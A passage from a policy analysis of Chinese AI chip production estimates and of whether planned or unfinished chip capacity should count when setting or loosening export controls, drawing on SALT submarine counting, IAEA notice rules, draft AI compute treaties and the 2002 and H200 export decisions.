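### Chips finished from foreign stock

Counting sales of finished chips avoids having to trace wafers, but those chips can contain parts made elsewhere. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. They also count 13 million foreign HBM stacks that reached China. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month between the announcement of US restrictions in December 2024 and the full compliance deadline.

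Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Most of the 2024 chips were 910Bs, which have one processor die, and 653,000 of the 2025 chips were 910Cs, which have two. The chips from both years would have needed roughly 2 million dies, so TSMC's dies could in principle have covered them all. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, but Huawei's shipment totals are no evidence of how many SMIC made.

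Chips finished from this stock add to the computing power available in China but aren't evidence of domestic production. If a threshold is based on what Chinese plants can make, analysts have to subtract the foreign parts, which requires estimating how many are left in the stock.

In its HBM estimate, Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. The chips Huawei had made by the end of 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, including stacks lost in failed packages. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. The result is sensitive to Huawei's assumed share. At 90 percent, 4.1 million stacks would remain, enough for 410,000 chips.

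Smuggling is even harder to measure. Epoch AI looks for unusual rises in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of supplying restricted HBM, then converts the excess into memory at $15 a gigabyte. Reuters' sources say HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. At $45 a gigabyte, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. The estimate also affects the 910C total, because memory smuggled in 2025 would have left more of the original stockpile for 2026.

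### Tools and buildings

Chip plants depend on machines from a few suppliers, many of which publish their sales by country. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), another SemiAnalysis report, estimated that Huawei's network of plants would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, which would have made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Purchases on that scale are good evidence that the buyer intends to make a lot of chips, and they are much more expensive to fake than a press release.

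Tool imports are poor evidence of where the machines end up. A buyer can have tools delivered to a warehouse and move them later. At one SMIC site, an automated overhead track carries wafers between two buildings. US restrictions applied to one building because it worked on advanced chips, while the other could import many tools by declaring that it made older types. Patel and colleagues argue that the two buildings work as a single plant. They conclude that US officials should treat all chip plants in China as interchangeable, which would mean using tool imports to estimate national capacity rather than the capacity of a particular plant.

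A chip plant may install tools years after buying them. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected US restrictions, according to SemiAnalysis, so its purchases that year overstated what it could soon produce. In later years, it could install the stockpiled tools without importing more. Customs records also leave out Chinese-made tools, including those from SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created.

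Sales of specialised machines can suggest which technology chipmakers are using. The Dutch company Besi is the leading maker of machines that bond individual dies directly onto a wafer, which Huawei could use to stack processor dies. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI treats this as a noisy signal because Besi's accounts do not identify the chips that its Chinese customers make. EV Group, a private competitor, doesn't publish accounts.

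Orders for materials may be a better guide to current output, because a plant uses up materials as it makes chips. ZDNet Korea's report of sample-sized orders was good evidence that CXMT was not about to mass-produce HBM3, regardless of its schedule. This method works best when outsiders can see all the suppliers, and it becomes less reliable as Chinese plants buy more from each other.

Satellite images can show new buildings, the spread of a site and sometimes a connection between two plants. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala used them to show that a company free to import advanced tools was building across the street from a restricted company that made advanced chips. But from above, a plant making AI dies looks much like a plant making car chips. Epoch AI estimates the power of data centres by counting their cooling equipment, but this method would not distinguish between the two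 kinds of plant.

### Filings, teardowns and tests

The wafer counts and revenue in listed companies' accounts are probably reliable for what they cover. The names companies give their manufacturing processes are probably less reliable. After US officials changed how they calculated the size of memory features in 2023, CXMT's process fell outside the controls, although CXMT had not changed the process. CXMT also began calling it a 19-nanometre process, after earlier calling it 17 and 18.5. A threshold based on the company's own label would have used a different figure for the same process.

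Teardowns avoid this problem because engineers open the package and examine and measure the dies. The research firm TechInsights measured the minimum size of one type of feature on CXMT's fourth-generation process at 14.8 nanometres. CXMT claims 11.95 nanometres for its fifth generation, which TechInsights had not yet analysed as of November 2026. Teardowns can also identify who made each part. One teardown of Huawei's 910C revealed TSMC dies and Korean memory.

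A teardown can't establish quantities. If 20 percent of a chip model's packages contained foreign dies, a random sample of ten packages would have an 89 percent chance of including at least one of them, but estimating the percentage would take many more. Outsiders also rarely get a random sample, since Huawei decides which customers receive which batches, and a chip bought this month may contain a die made two years ago.

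DeepSeek had failed to train an earlier model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but in November 2026 it was using them to train its next flagship, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If the training succeeds, it will be strong evidence that large groups of Ascends can work together, but not of where Huawei got the dies and memory or how many more Ascends it can make.

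Test results have a similar limit. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon were evaluating CXMT's HBM3E in September, and one of Reuters' sources said the memory's performance was closer to that of SK Hynix's HBM3. The tests can show that CXMT can make a working stack and roughly how good it is. They can't show its yield, because a maker with a 20 percent yield can still send its customers only good samples.

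An inspector inside the plant could estimate output much more accurately by comparing records of wafer starts with finished wafers, scrap and purchases of materials. The inspector would have to return over several months, because one day's production could be a special run, and would also need access to the memory and packaging plants. There don't seem to be public reports of outside inspectors doing this at SMIC or CXMT. For now, estimates of Chinese AI chip production combine company data with leaks, sales records and assumptions.

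### Why the estimates differ

Market researchers mostly count shipments instead of tracing the production chain. Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that the research firm IDC found Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026. Global Times reports in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* that another firm, TrendForce, expected China's shipments of high-end AI chips to reach 5 million for the year. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because IDC's covers one company for six months and TrendForce's covers China for a full year.

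| Estimate | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 910Cs that CXMT's HBM could support in 2026 | 250,000–300,000 |
| Epoch AI | Ascends with Chinese-made HBM in 2026 | 240,000 |
| Epoch AI | All Ascends made in 2026 | 1.5 million |
| IDC | Huawei AI chips shipped, January to June 2026 | 572,000 |
| TrendForce | High-end AI chips shipped in 2026, all companies | 5 million |

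IDC's count offers a partial check on Epoch AI's total. To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 928,000 chips in the second half, 62 percent more than in the first. That is possible because Huawei planned to introduce the 950DT late in the year, but it would be a steep increase during a memory shortage. The comparison is inexact because a chip shipped in January may have been made in 2025, and IDC may include smaller chips that Epoch AI leaves out.

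Half of Epoch AI's total comes from a press report that Huawei *planned* to ship 750,000 950PRs. Epoch AI judged that CXMT could supply the memory, but it did not observe the chips. The Wall Street Journal's report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends matches the total but adds little independent support, because it also describes Huawei's expectations.

Assumptions about timing can affect an estimate more than any disagreement over the facts. Epoch AI estimated 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM by treating SemiAnalysis's HBM wafer figures as December rates and applying a five-month lag. Without those two assumptions, the same figures would give about 960,000.

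## Should unfinished capacity count when a government tightens or sets a limit?

A government often has to decide whether to restrict a chip plant before it can know what the plant will make. If it waits for the first AI chips, the plant will already have the machines to make them, but acting on the announcement may mean restricting a plant like HSMC's in Wuhan, which never made a chip. Arms-control negotiators faced the same choice over half-built submarines.

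### The case for acting early, and what it costs

The case is strongest for chipmaking tools, because they last longer than the chips they make. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting work on superhuman AI, treats the two differently in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft presumes approval when members sell AI chips to each other, because the chips are typically useful for only a few years. Tools could keep producing chips long after a country left the treaty, so each transfer of tools would need the consent of a council whose first members would be the United States and China.

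Controls also get harder to enforce once the tools arrive. A commenter warned BIS that Chinese plants might resell a whole production line to a maker of military products. BIS replied in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that such transfers already need authorisation, that toolmakers' staff typically work on site, and that Chinese import certificates help officials spot diversion. These checks are less useful for tools that a buyer stores in a warehouse and moves later than for machines running in a known plant.

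A government that acts late still has some options. Patel and colleagues think existing Chinese plants would be severely handicapped within six months if the United States blocked sales and servicing of all equipment with any US content. But the ban would also harm plants that make ordinary chips, and it would anger allies whose toolmakers lost the business.

Acting early can also do harm. If the concern proves unfounded, the toolmaker has lost a sale and investors may be left with a building they cannot equip. Some of the damage outlasts the restriction. Many companies told BIS that its 2022 controls encouraged foreign firms to design US parts out of their products, and those customers may not return if BIS lifts the controls.

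Owners also change their behaviour when they expect a restriction. They buy early, as Samsung's Chinese customers did in the month before the December 2024 memory controls took full effect. They can also split a project between companies, as when Pengjin High-Tech, which was unrestricted, was building across the street from PXW, a restricted chipmaker. Patel and colleagues argue that new companies can appear faster than officials can restrict them. If officials start acting on published plans, owners will probably publish fewer of them.

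### How likely does a plan have to be?

Suppose a government must either restrict a project now or wait until it is running. Let *p* be the chance that the project is real, *C* the harm from a needless restriction, and *L* the harm from waiting when the project is real.

| | Project is real | Project is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 0 | *C* |
| Wait | *L* | 0 |

Restricting now has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Restricting is cheaper when

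(1 − *p*) × *C* < *p* × *L*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If *C* is 1 and *L* is 9, the bar is 10 percent. If the two are equal, it is 50 percent, and if a needless restriction does four times as much harm as waiting, it is 80 percent. With a 10 percent bar, a government that restricted ten projects, each with an 11 percent chance of being real, would expect about nine of those restrictions to be needless.

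The top left of the table is zero even though restricting a real project does some harm, so *L* has to be a net figure, the harm the restriction would prevent minus the harm it would do. If the buyer can get the same tools elsewhere, the restriction prevents little harm and *L* is small, however dangerous the plant is.

The meaning of "real" depends on the restriction. A tool sold to a plant that opens three years late still makes chips, so for a tool control *p* is the chance that the plant ever opens, times the chance that it then makes the restricted kind of chip. For a limit that applies only next year, *p* is also multiplied by the chance that the plant is ready in time. A plant with a 50 percent chance of opening, and a 30 percent chance of making AI chips if it opens, has a *p* of 15 percent for the tool control. If it also has only a 50 percent chance of being ready next year, its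 *p* for the annual limit is 7.5 percent, which is below the bar.

The rule leaves out partial measures. Suppose the government could let the tools through if the plant accepts inspections. If the project isn't real, the loss is 0.2. If it is real, inspectors catch some of the problem and the loss falls from 9 to 3. At a *p* of 10 percent, a full restriction and waiting each have an expected loss of 0.9, while inspections have an expected loss of 0.48. With these numbers, inspections have the lowest expected loss for any *p* between about 3 and 21 percent, so the *p* needed to justify a full restriction rises from 10 to about 21 percent.

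It also leaves out the value of waiting for evidence, which depends heavily on whether the evidence arrives before the step that is hard to undo. At a *p* of 20 percent, the expected loss is 0.8 from restricting now and 1.8 from waiting. But suppose satellite images will settle the question in three months, and a three-month delay causes a loss of only 0.5 if the project is real. The government can then wait for the images before deciding, at an expected loss of 0.1. If the tools will arrive before the images, the delay causes the full loss of 9 if the project is real, and the expected loss from waiting is again 1.8.

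The rule is least helpful when someone puts an enormous value on *L*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that many experts see around a 10 percent chance that AI advances will cause human extinction, and argues that governments don't accept even far smaller risks in other fields, such as the nuclear industry. (That 10 percent is part of *L* and is unrelated to the 10 percent bar above.) If *L* is a million times *C*, the bar is one in a million, and almost any announced project clears it, so the rule can't be used to separate serious projects from empty announcements. It would be more useful to estimate how much stopping this one plant reduces the overall risk, which might be very little if ten others are going ahead.

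### How US tool controls treat an unfinished plant

The United States avoids the forecast for some machines by requiring a licence to send its most sensitive chipmaking tools to any plant in China, whatever the plant makes. For other items, officials rely on exporters to judge what a plant does, or they put the plant's owner on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive items under US export controls.

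The exporter's duty comes from section 744.23 of the export regulations. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that an item will be used to develop or produce chips at a "facility" in China where "production" of advanced chips "occurs". For processors, advanced means roughly the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and below. Three of the terms determine how an unfinished plant fares:

- **Facility** means the building where the advanced production takes place, under BIS's guidance. This is why two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track could have different legal treatment.
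- **Production** covers all production stages, from product engineering to quality assurance. The regulations put pilot production under "development" instead, so a plant that has only run trial wafers may not yet be a place where production occurs.
- **Knowledge** means the same as in the November 2026 remote-access rule, so awareness of a high probability is enough.

The text doesn't clearly settle whether the rule covers an empty building. Read literally, it does not, because no production "occurs" there. But the rule also refers to how the item "will be used", and knowledge includes knowledge of future events. An exporter who has seen plans for a 7-nanometre line would be rash to argue that the line doesn't exist yet.

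A second provision covers many of these cases anyway. For chipmaking equipment and materials, an exporter needs a licence if it knows the items will be used to make chips at a Chinese facility but does not know whether advanced production occurs there. Many half-built plants fit that description. In terms of the error-cost rule, BIS has set a very low threshold, since ignorance alone is enough to require a licence. A false alarm also does fairly little harm, because the exporter can apply and BIS can grant the licence.

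The weakness is that a buyer can remove the uncertainty about what its plant will make by saying that it will make older chips. Patel and colleagues call such compliance statements flimsy, and they are harder to disprove when the plant is unfinished, because there are no chips to take apart.

The Entity List deals with plans more directly. The regulations let officials list an organisation if specific facts suggest that it poses a significant risk of *becoming* involved in activities against US security interests. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) says that the listings published alongside it are meant to impair "current or potential" development or production of advanced chips. Companies had asked BIS to name the plants so that they would not have to identify them themselves.

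PXW appears to have been an early case of a company being listed for unfinished capacity. BIS listed it in December 2022, while it was still building its plant in Shenzhen. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues pointed out that a new plant belonging to Pensun, another Shenzhen company, stood next to a listed SMIC plant but was not listed itself. BIS added Pensun that December.

These cases are mixed evidence for acting early. Listing PXW before it made chips did not stop Pengjin from building across the street, so the restriction probably prevented less harm than its timing suggests. A mistaken listing is also hard to reverse, because the committee that runs the list can add names by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove them. This raises *C*, and therefore the bar for acting early.

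The cost to US toolmakers has been modest so far. Applied Materials estimated that the rules closed off more than 10 percent of its Chinese market, but it grew faster than the industry in 2023. Lam Research lost a Chinese memory maker that was perhaps its largest customer, and Patel and colleagues say Lam recovered within a year. They conclude that toolmakers have exaggerated the harm. However, part of the boom came from Chinese buyers exploiting gaps in the rules and stocking up before officials closed them. Those sales reduced toolmakers' losses but also weakened the controls, so they are a poor guide to what a tighter control would cost.

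### Counting submarines that were still being built

States that agree on a limit have to decide what counts on the day it starts. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem in 1972, when the SALT I arms talks produced a five-year freeze on missile launchers. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) treated unfinished weapons as part of what each side already had:

- Neither side could start building new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, but each could finish those already under active construction.
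- The limit on submarines and their launchers started from the numbers "operational and under construction" on the day of signing.
- The Soviet Union could go above a baseline of 740 submarine launchers, up to 950, only by retiring older launchers. The United States had a baseline of 656 and a ceiling of 710.

A freeze like this benefits whoever has started the most projects by the cut-off. It also requires both sides to agree on which projects each has started, and they did not agree.

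US intelligence noticed that new Soviet submarines were appearing in an odd order and wrongly concluded that construction had sped up. Later photographs showed that it had slowed down because the Soviets were modifying the design. *Memorandum From Philip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt* told Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that press leaks and American negotiators had already passed the inflated estimates to the Soviets. The 12 boats in the construction halls might each have 12 or 16 launchers, so those boats alone could hold 144 to 192 launchers.

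In Moscow that May, the Soviet side claimed 48 modern submarines, and a Soviet official multiplied 48 by 16 to get 768 launchers (State Department, *Memorandum of Conversations*). Kissinger had called 48 unacceptable and said that 41 to 43 matched the real situation (*Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, 1972). He also had a political reason to want a low baseline, because Congress would expect the Soviets to retire some old boats on the way to their ceiling.

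| Count of modern Soviet submarines, finished or not | Submarines | Launchers |
|---|---|---|
| US estimate for the end of May 1972, before the correction | 43–45 | 690–720 |
| Corrected estimate | 41 | about 604 |
| US range in late May | 41–43 | 608–652 |
| Soviet claim | 48 | 768 |

The baseline of 740 came partly from arithmetic. Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, explained that adding 100 launchers on older submarines to the US range gave 708 to 752. The planned ceiling of 950, minus 209 old land-based missiles that the Soviets could trade in, gave 741. The negotiators rounded this to 740, which fell within the range.

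The United States and the Soviet Union never settled what "under construction" meant for submarines. The American definition covered submarines on building ways, in launch basins, being fitted out or on sea trials. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*, the Soviets thought construction began when the hull arrived in the construction hall. At that meeting, in June 1972, a CIA official said that hull sections for the next submarine were lined up outside a hall, waiting to go in. A regulator could similarly have to decide whether crates of AI chips beside an unfinished data centre count as capacity under construction.

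The agreement could work without a shared definition because it fixed the baseline as a number and required the dismantling of old launchers to begin at a visible event, the start of a replacement submarine's sea trials. A Pentagon official said in June that the Americans had a problem with submarines under construction but could track them once they went to sea.

This left a loophole. Kenneth Rush, the deputy defence secretary, asked what would stop the Soviets from building nine or ten submarines, keeping them in port for five years and then launching them all. Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator, replied that either side could build as many as it liked if it didn't launch them, though the other could treat this as bad faith and withdraw.

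The 1979 *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II) addressed both problems. It counted weapons from "the final stage of construction", which for submarine launchers meant the start of sea trials. A separate clause barred each side from having more weapons under construction than a normal schedule would require. SALT II never entered into force, so there is no good record of how well this combination would have worked. The design is sensible because it keeps unfinished weapons out of the main count, while a looser limit stops either side from stockpiling them.

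### When to declare a nuclear plant

A duty to give notice is a much lighter measure than a limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has used two versions. The original Code 3.1 normally required states to submit design information for a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. Under the modified version, a state must provide this information as soon as it decides to build the facility or to authorise construction, whichever comes first, and must add detail as the project advances.

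Iran shows why the date matters. It accepted the modified code in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was returning to the original, saying its parliament had not ratified the change. In September 2009 it told the IAEA about an enrichment plant already under construction at Fordow. Under the original code, notice was not yet due. The IAEA held that Iran could not drop the modified code on its own and that the notice was therefore late.

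Iran resumed applying the modified code under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in February 2021, after its parliament passed a law ending several inspection measures. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says that the code remains a legal obligation and that, among states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, only Iran doesn't apply it. Iran has announced new reactors without sending the agency early design information for any of them. A text for the agency's board, published by the IAEA (2026), says that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally. Iran replied to the agency in February 2026 that military attacks had made normal inspections legally untenable and impracticable.

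Notice of a new facility is of limited use without inspection. In June 2025 the IAEA cancelled a visit to examine a new Iranian enrichment plant because Israel had begun attacking Iran's nuclear sites. A year later, the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was.

The modified code fits the error-cost rule well. A state that declares a reactor and then abandons it has only done some unnecessary paperwork, so *C* is tiny and it makes sense to require notice even when the project may never happen. A version for data centres should also tie notice to the decision to build, because construction times vary so much. For a reactor that takes many years to build, 180 days' notice leaves inspectors little time. But for xAI's Memphis cluster, which took 122 days to build, notice 180 days before the chips arrived would have been due before work began.

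### Draft agreements on AI compute

The most detailed draft, from MIRI, mostly counts chips that exist. Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. A finished data centre with no chips would have nothing to register, but monitors would track new chips from the factory to where they are installed, so they should know when chips start arriving at the data centre.

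The draft counts plans in two other places. Developers would have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOPs before starting it and get approval from US and Chinese inspectors. Runs above 10^24 FLOPs would be banned. Monitoring would cover plants that are "potentially producing" AI chips, which could include unfinished ones, though the draft leaves the definition to an annex.

The draft treaty would also let the governing council cap each year's chip production, to prevent a country from building up spare capacity and then leaving the treaty. A cap on output wouldn't prevent this by itself. A country could build large plants, run them at a fraction of their capacity and increase production after withdrawing, much as Rush feared the Soviets would do with submarines. The draft's control on tool transfers is the better safeguard, although it wouldn't cover tools that a country makes for itself.

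Other proposals count computation as it happens. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests an international agency that would receive reports of the computation used for AI and agree limits that become law in member countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys several such schemes, including a "Global Compute Pause Button", and finds that they depend on technology that isn't ready, such as reliable meters built into chips. MIRI's draft would start with on-site inspectors instead, because it estimates that secure on-chip controls are probably two to five years away. Using inspectors makes the plan more feasible technically, but the draft concedes that the political will doesn't exist.

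All of these proposals borrow from nuclear arms control, and the comparison is partly sound. A reactor without uranium and a data centre without chips are both fairly harmless, so it makes sense to track the scarce input in each case. Both fields also count units whose capacity can grow. SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and SALT II had to add limits on missiles with several warheads. Similarly, the amount of compute that a megawatt can power may increase. Even a fixed FLOP limit loosens over time as better algorithms get more out of each operation, which is why MIRI's draft also restricts research.

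The comparison is weaker on visibility. A submarine must go to sea to be useful, which exposes it to satellites, while a data centre becomes useful once its chips have power and a network, which may not change anything outside. A chip's function is also harder to recognise by sight than a missile's, although MIRI thinks inspectors could identify current AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits.

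A mistaken restriction on compute would also do more harm than one on submarines. If the Americans had needlessly delayed a Soviet submarine in 1972, civilians would have lost nothing. A needless restriction on a data centre or chip plant can hold up hospitals, phone makers and ordinary software companies, so *C* is larger and governments should require stronger evidence. MIRI, however, puts *L* very high. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty survived several countries getting the bomb, but MIRI argues that a single country building a superintelligence would be as dangerous as a full-scale nuclear war. Someone who accepts that will want to act on much weaker evidence than someone who thinks a rival's data centre mainly threatens market share.

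## Should a rival's planned production be a reason to loosen export controls?

The usual argument for loosening an export control is foreign availability, the claim that buyers can get a comparable item elsewhere. US regulations set out what an exporter has to prove to make this argument. In December 2025 the United States decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, partly because of a more speculative version of the argument that relied on competing supply, most of which did not exist yet.

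### What the regulations count as available

BIS's *Part 768*, the part of the export regulations on foreign availability, requires a source outside the United States and has three other criteria:

- An item is "available-in-fact" if the buyer's country makes it or can get it from a third country.
- There is a "sufficient quantity" if the supply makes the US control ineffective. For China and other "controlled countries", that means enough to meet the country's *military* needs, so that US exports would add little to its military potential.
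- An item is of "comparable quality" if it has the characteristics that the US control specifies and is similar in function, technical approach, performance, service life and anything else that matters to the control.

A chip that exists only on a roadmap fails the first criterion, which is written in the present tense, and nobody can test its quality. Future output is more likely to count toward quantity. The regulation's examples of useful evidence include serial production, inventories, excess capacity at a foreign plant, and market studies that cover installed tooling and monthly production rates. Suppose a Chinese plant makes 20,000 AI chips a month with half its machines idle. The idle machines would support a claim that it could make up to 40,000. A second plant the company hopes to open in 2028 would add nothing to that claim, because it has no tools, stock or production yet.

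The examples are illustrative, so an exporter could still submit a rival's expansion plans. But one kind of evidence is usually not enough to meet any of the criteria, and BIS also considers how reliable each source is.

If China's armed forces needed 50,000 AI chips and Huawei could supply that many of comparable quality, the supply might be sufficient under a test based on military needs, even while Chinese internet companies were short of millions of chips. A government that also worries about commercial AI developers would want a stricter test.

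An exporter can ask for an assessment of foreign availability, and the Commerce secretary then has four months to decide. If the secretary finds foreign availability, BIS must remove the control unless the President overrides the finding. An override lasts six months, or up to 18 with an extension, while US diplomats try to persuade the supplying country to stop. This makes sense when the supplier is an ally, but much less sense when China is both the supplier and the target, because China would have to agree to make fewer chips so that the United States could keep restricting it.

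Part 768 probably doesn't govern AI chips directly, because it applies only to items controlled for national security, and the regulations give "regional stability" as the main reason for controlling advanced AI chips. It is also dated, and still lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as controlled countries. Even so, its criteria are a reasonable way to judge a foreign-availability claim about AI chips.

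### The supercomputer decision of 2002

In January 2002 President George W. Bush raised the speed above which exporters needed a licence to send computers to countries such as China, India and Russia. The limit went from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. According to IT World Canada, the administration had concluded that other countries would supply such systems if the United States did not. In its report to Congress, the administration named ten companies and predicted that servers close to the new limit, with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, would be widely available in early 2002.

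The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, contacted all ten companies. Only Unisys was making such a server in May 2002, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to, citing a lack of software and customers. A market research firm's data showed that nobody had shipped one in the first quarter. So the servers were effectively not on sale when the President raised the limit. Five of the ten companies were foreign, and none of them made the server, so the list included no foreign source for it.

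The forecast came from the industry. The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, whose co-chairs included Unisys's director of government affairs, had written in August 2001 to ask for a higher limit. Defense Department officials told GAO that industry representatives had claimed that the servers would flood the market, that China was the important long-term market, and that foreign competitors would capture it if the limit stayed where it was. Commerce did no foreign-availability assessment. Its officials said the industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources. Commerce officials looked at the manufacturers' websites, but GAO found nothing in the material they collected to show that the ten companies planned to introduce these servers.

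Waiting a year would probably have cost US companies little. In 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above the old limit and approved 15 of them, including six for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold none of these computers to China, Russia or India that year.

The administration's better argument, which did not depend on a forecast, was that buyers could link many slower computers that needed no licence, a practice called clustering. The State Department said clusters could handle the vast majority of the same work and that two US nuclear weapons laboratories were moving toward them. GAO had written in 2000 that clustering made controls on individual machines ineffective. But an October 2001 Defense Department study found that clusters did not match stand-alone machines, and GAO pointed out that they were slower and harder to operate.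 Officials could have tested the clustering argument on existing computers, but the report to Congress relied on the Itanium servers. Commerce later conceded that the market for those servers "may not have materialized as quickly as anticipated".

The evidence was weak on other occasions besides 2002. GAO's 1998 report *Export Controls* found significant limitations in the Stanford University study used to support an earlier loosening of controls. In 2006, GAO concluded that the executive branch had revised the limits several times without adequate justification.

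### The H200 decision

In June 2025 the Commerce Department estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. By December, according to press reports, White House officials expected Huawei could make millions in 2026. On 8 December the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best Nvidia chip China could previously buy.

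BIS turned the announcement into the January 2026 rule described earlier. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that H200s shipped to China through the United States also faced a 25 percent tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months, arguing that keeping US chipmakers out of China helped their Chinese competitors.

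There doesn't seem to be a published foreign-availability assessment behind the decision. The most detailed reply to the White House's view of Huawei came from Chris McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He compared both companies' public roadmaps and then multiplied the speed of their chips by assumed production:

| Chips made | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
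|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, median case | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Huawei, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Nvidia | 4,500,000 | 6,750,000 | 10,125,000 |

The median case follows the high end of public estimates for 2025, and the aggressive case doubles it. McGuire assumes that Nvidia's output grows by 50 percent a year, which he calls conservative, and that each new Nvidia chip makes up 20 percent of the company's production in its first year and 80 percent in its second.

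In the aggressive case, Huawei makes 30 percent as many chips as Nvidia in 2026 but only 4 or 5 percent as much computing power (McGuire's article gives both figures). Huawei's computing power falls to 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027 because Nvidia's chips improve faster. In the median case, it falls from just under 3 percent to 1 percent. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's computing power.

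McGuire noted that Huawei's new chips for 2026 had a lower total processing performance (TPP) than its existing 910C. DeepSeek's researchers had found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, which has less memory bandwidth than the H200. Under Part 768, the 910C would have been available-in-fact in December 2025 but would probably have failed the quality criterion.

The extra computing power China would get from US chips is a better measure of whether the controls work than Huawei's share of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia sells to the whole world. McGuire estimated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would equal about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia made that year. Adding them to Huawei's 4 or 5 percent in the aggressive case would roughly triple China's new supply. He concluded that China could not make that much on its own until 2028 or 2029.

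These figures leave out other Chinese chipmakers. McGuire thought Cambricon might add about 12 percent to Huawei's computing power, which would not change his conclusion. The assumption of 3 million exports turned out to matter far more.

### What Huawei made in 2026

No full-year production figure for Huawei was public by December 2026, but the partial evidence suggests a number between McGuire's two cases. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascends. IDC counted 572,000 chips in the first half, so to reach even 2 million, Huawei would have needed about 1.43 million in the second half, two and a half times as many. The White House's "millions" therefore looks too high.

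The 200,000 figure for 2025 looks too low. Baptista and Pan report that, by IDC's count, Huawei shipped more than 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025 alone. By the first half of 2026, shipments had grown by at most 91 percent. If full-year shipments grew at the same rate from SemiAnalysis's estimate of 805,000 for 2025, Huawei would ship about 1.5 million chips in 2026. That agrees with Epoch AI's total, although the two estimates share some sources.

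The Commerce Department may have been counting something narrower, such as chips made entirely in China. Because so many of Huawei's chips contained foreign parts, 200,000 domestic chips and 805,000 shipped chips could both be roughly right for 2025.

Counting chips exaggerates how close Huawei came to replacing US supply. Half of Epoch AI's 1.5 million are Ascend 950PRs. If these are about half as fast as an H200, like the 950DT, and all the others match the 910C at about 80 percent, Huawei's output for the year equals at most 975,000 H200s:

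(750,000 × 0.5) + (750,000 × 0.8) = 975,000

That uses advertised speeds, which flatter Huawei.

Huawei's next chips could change the comparison. McGuire used a roadmap on which the Ascend 960, Huawei's first chip to beat the H200, would arrive in the last quarter of 2027. In September 2026 Huawei split the 960 into two versions and brought the training version forward by three quarters, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). That version, the 960DT, is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the other, the 960PR, in the third, according to Heute's *Huawei zeigt KI-Supercomputer mit 4.096 Prozessoren*. Huawei claims 8 × 10^18 8-bit operations a second for a system of up to 4,096 processors. That implies a TPP of about 15,600 per processor, almost the same as the H100 and H200.

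If Huawei ships the 960DT on time and in volume, the quality argument for keeping the H200 from China will be much weaker by late 2027. But as of December 2026 Huawei had only announced the 960DT, and Peddie noted that the company had admitted it could not keep up with demand.

### What became of the H200s

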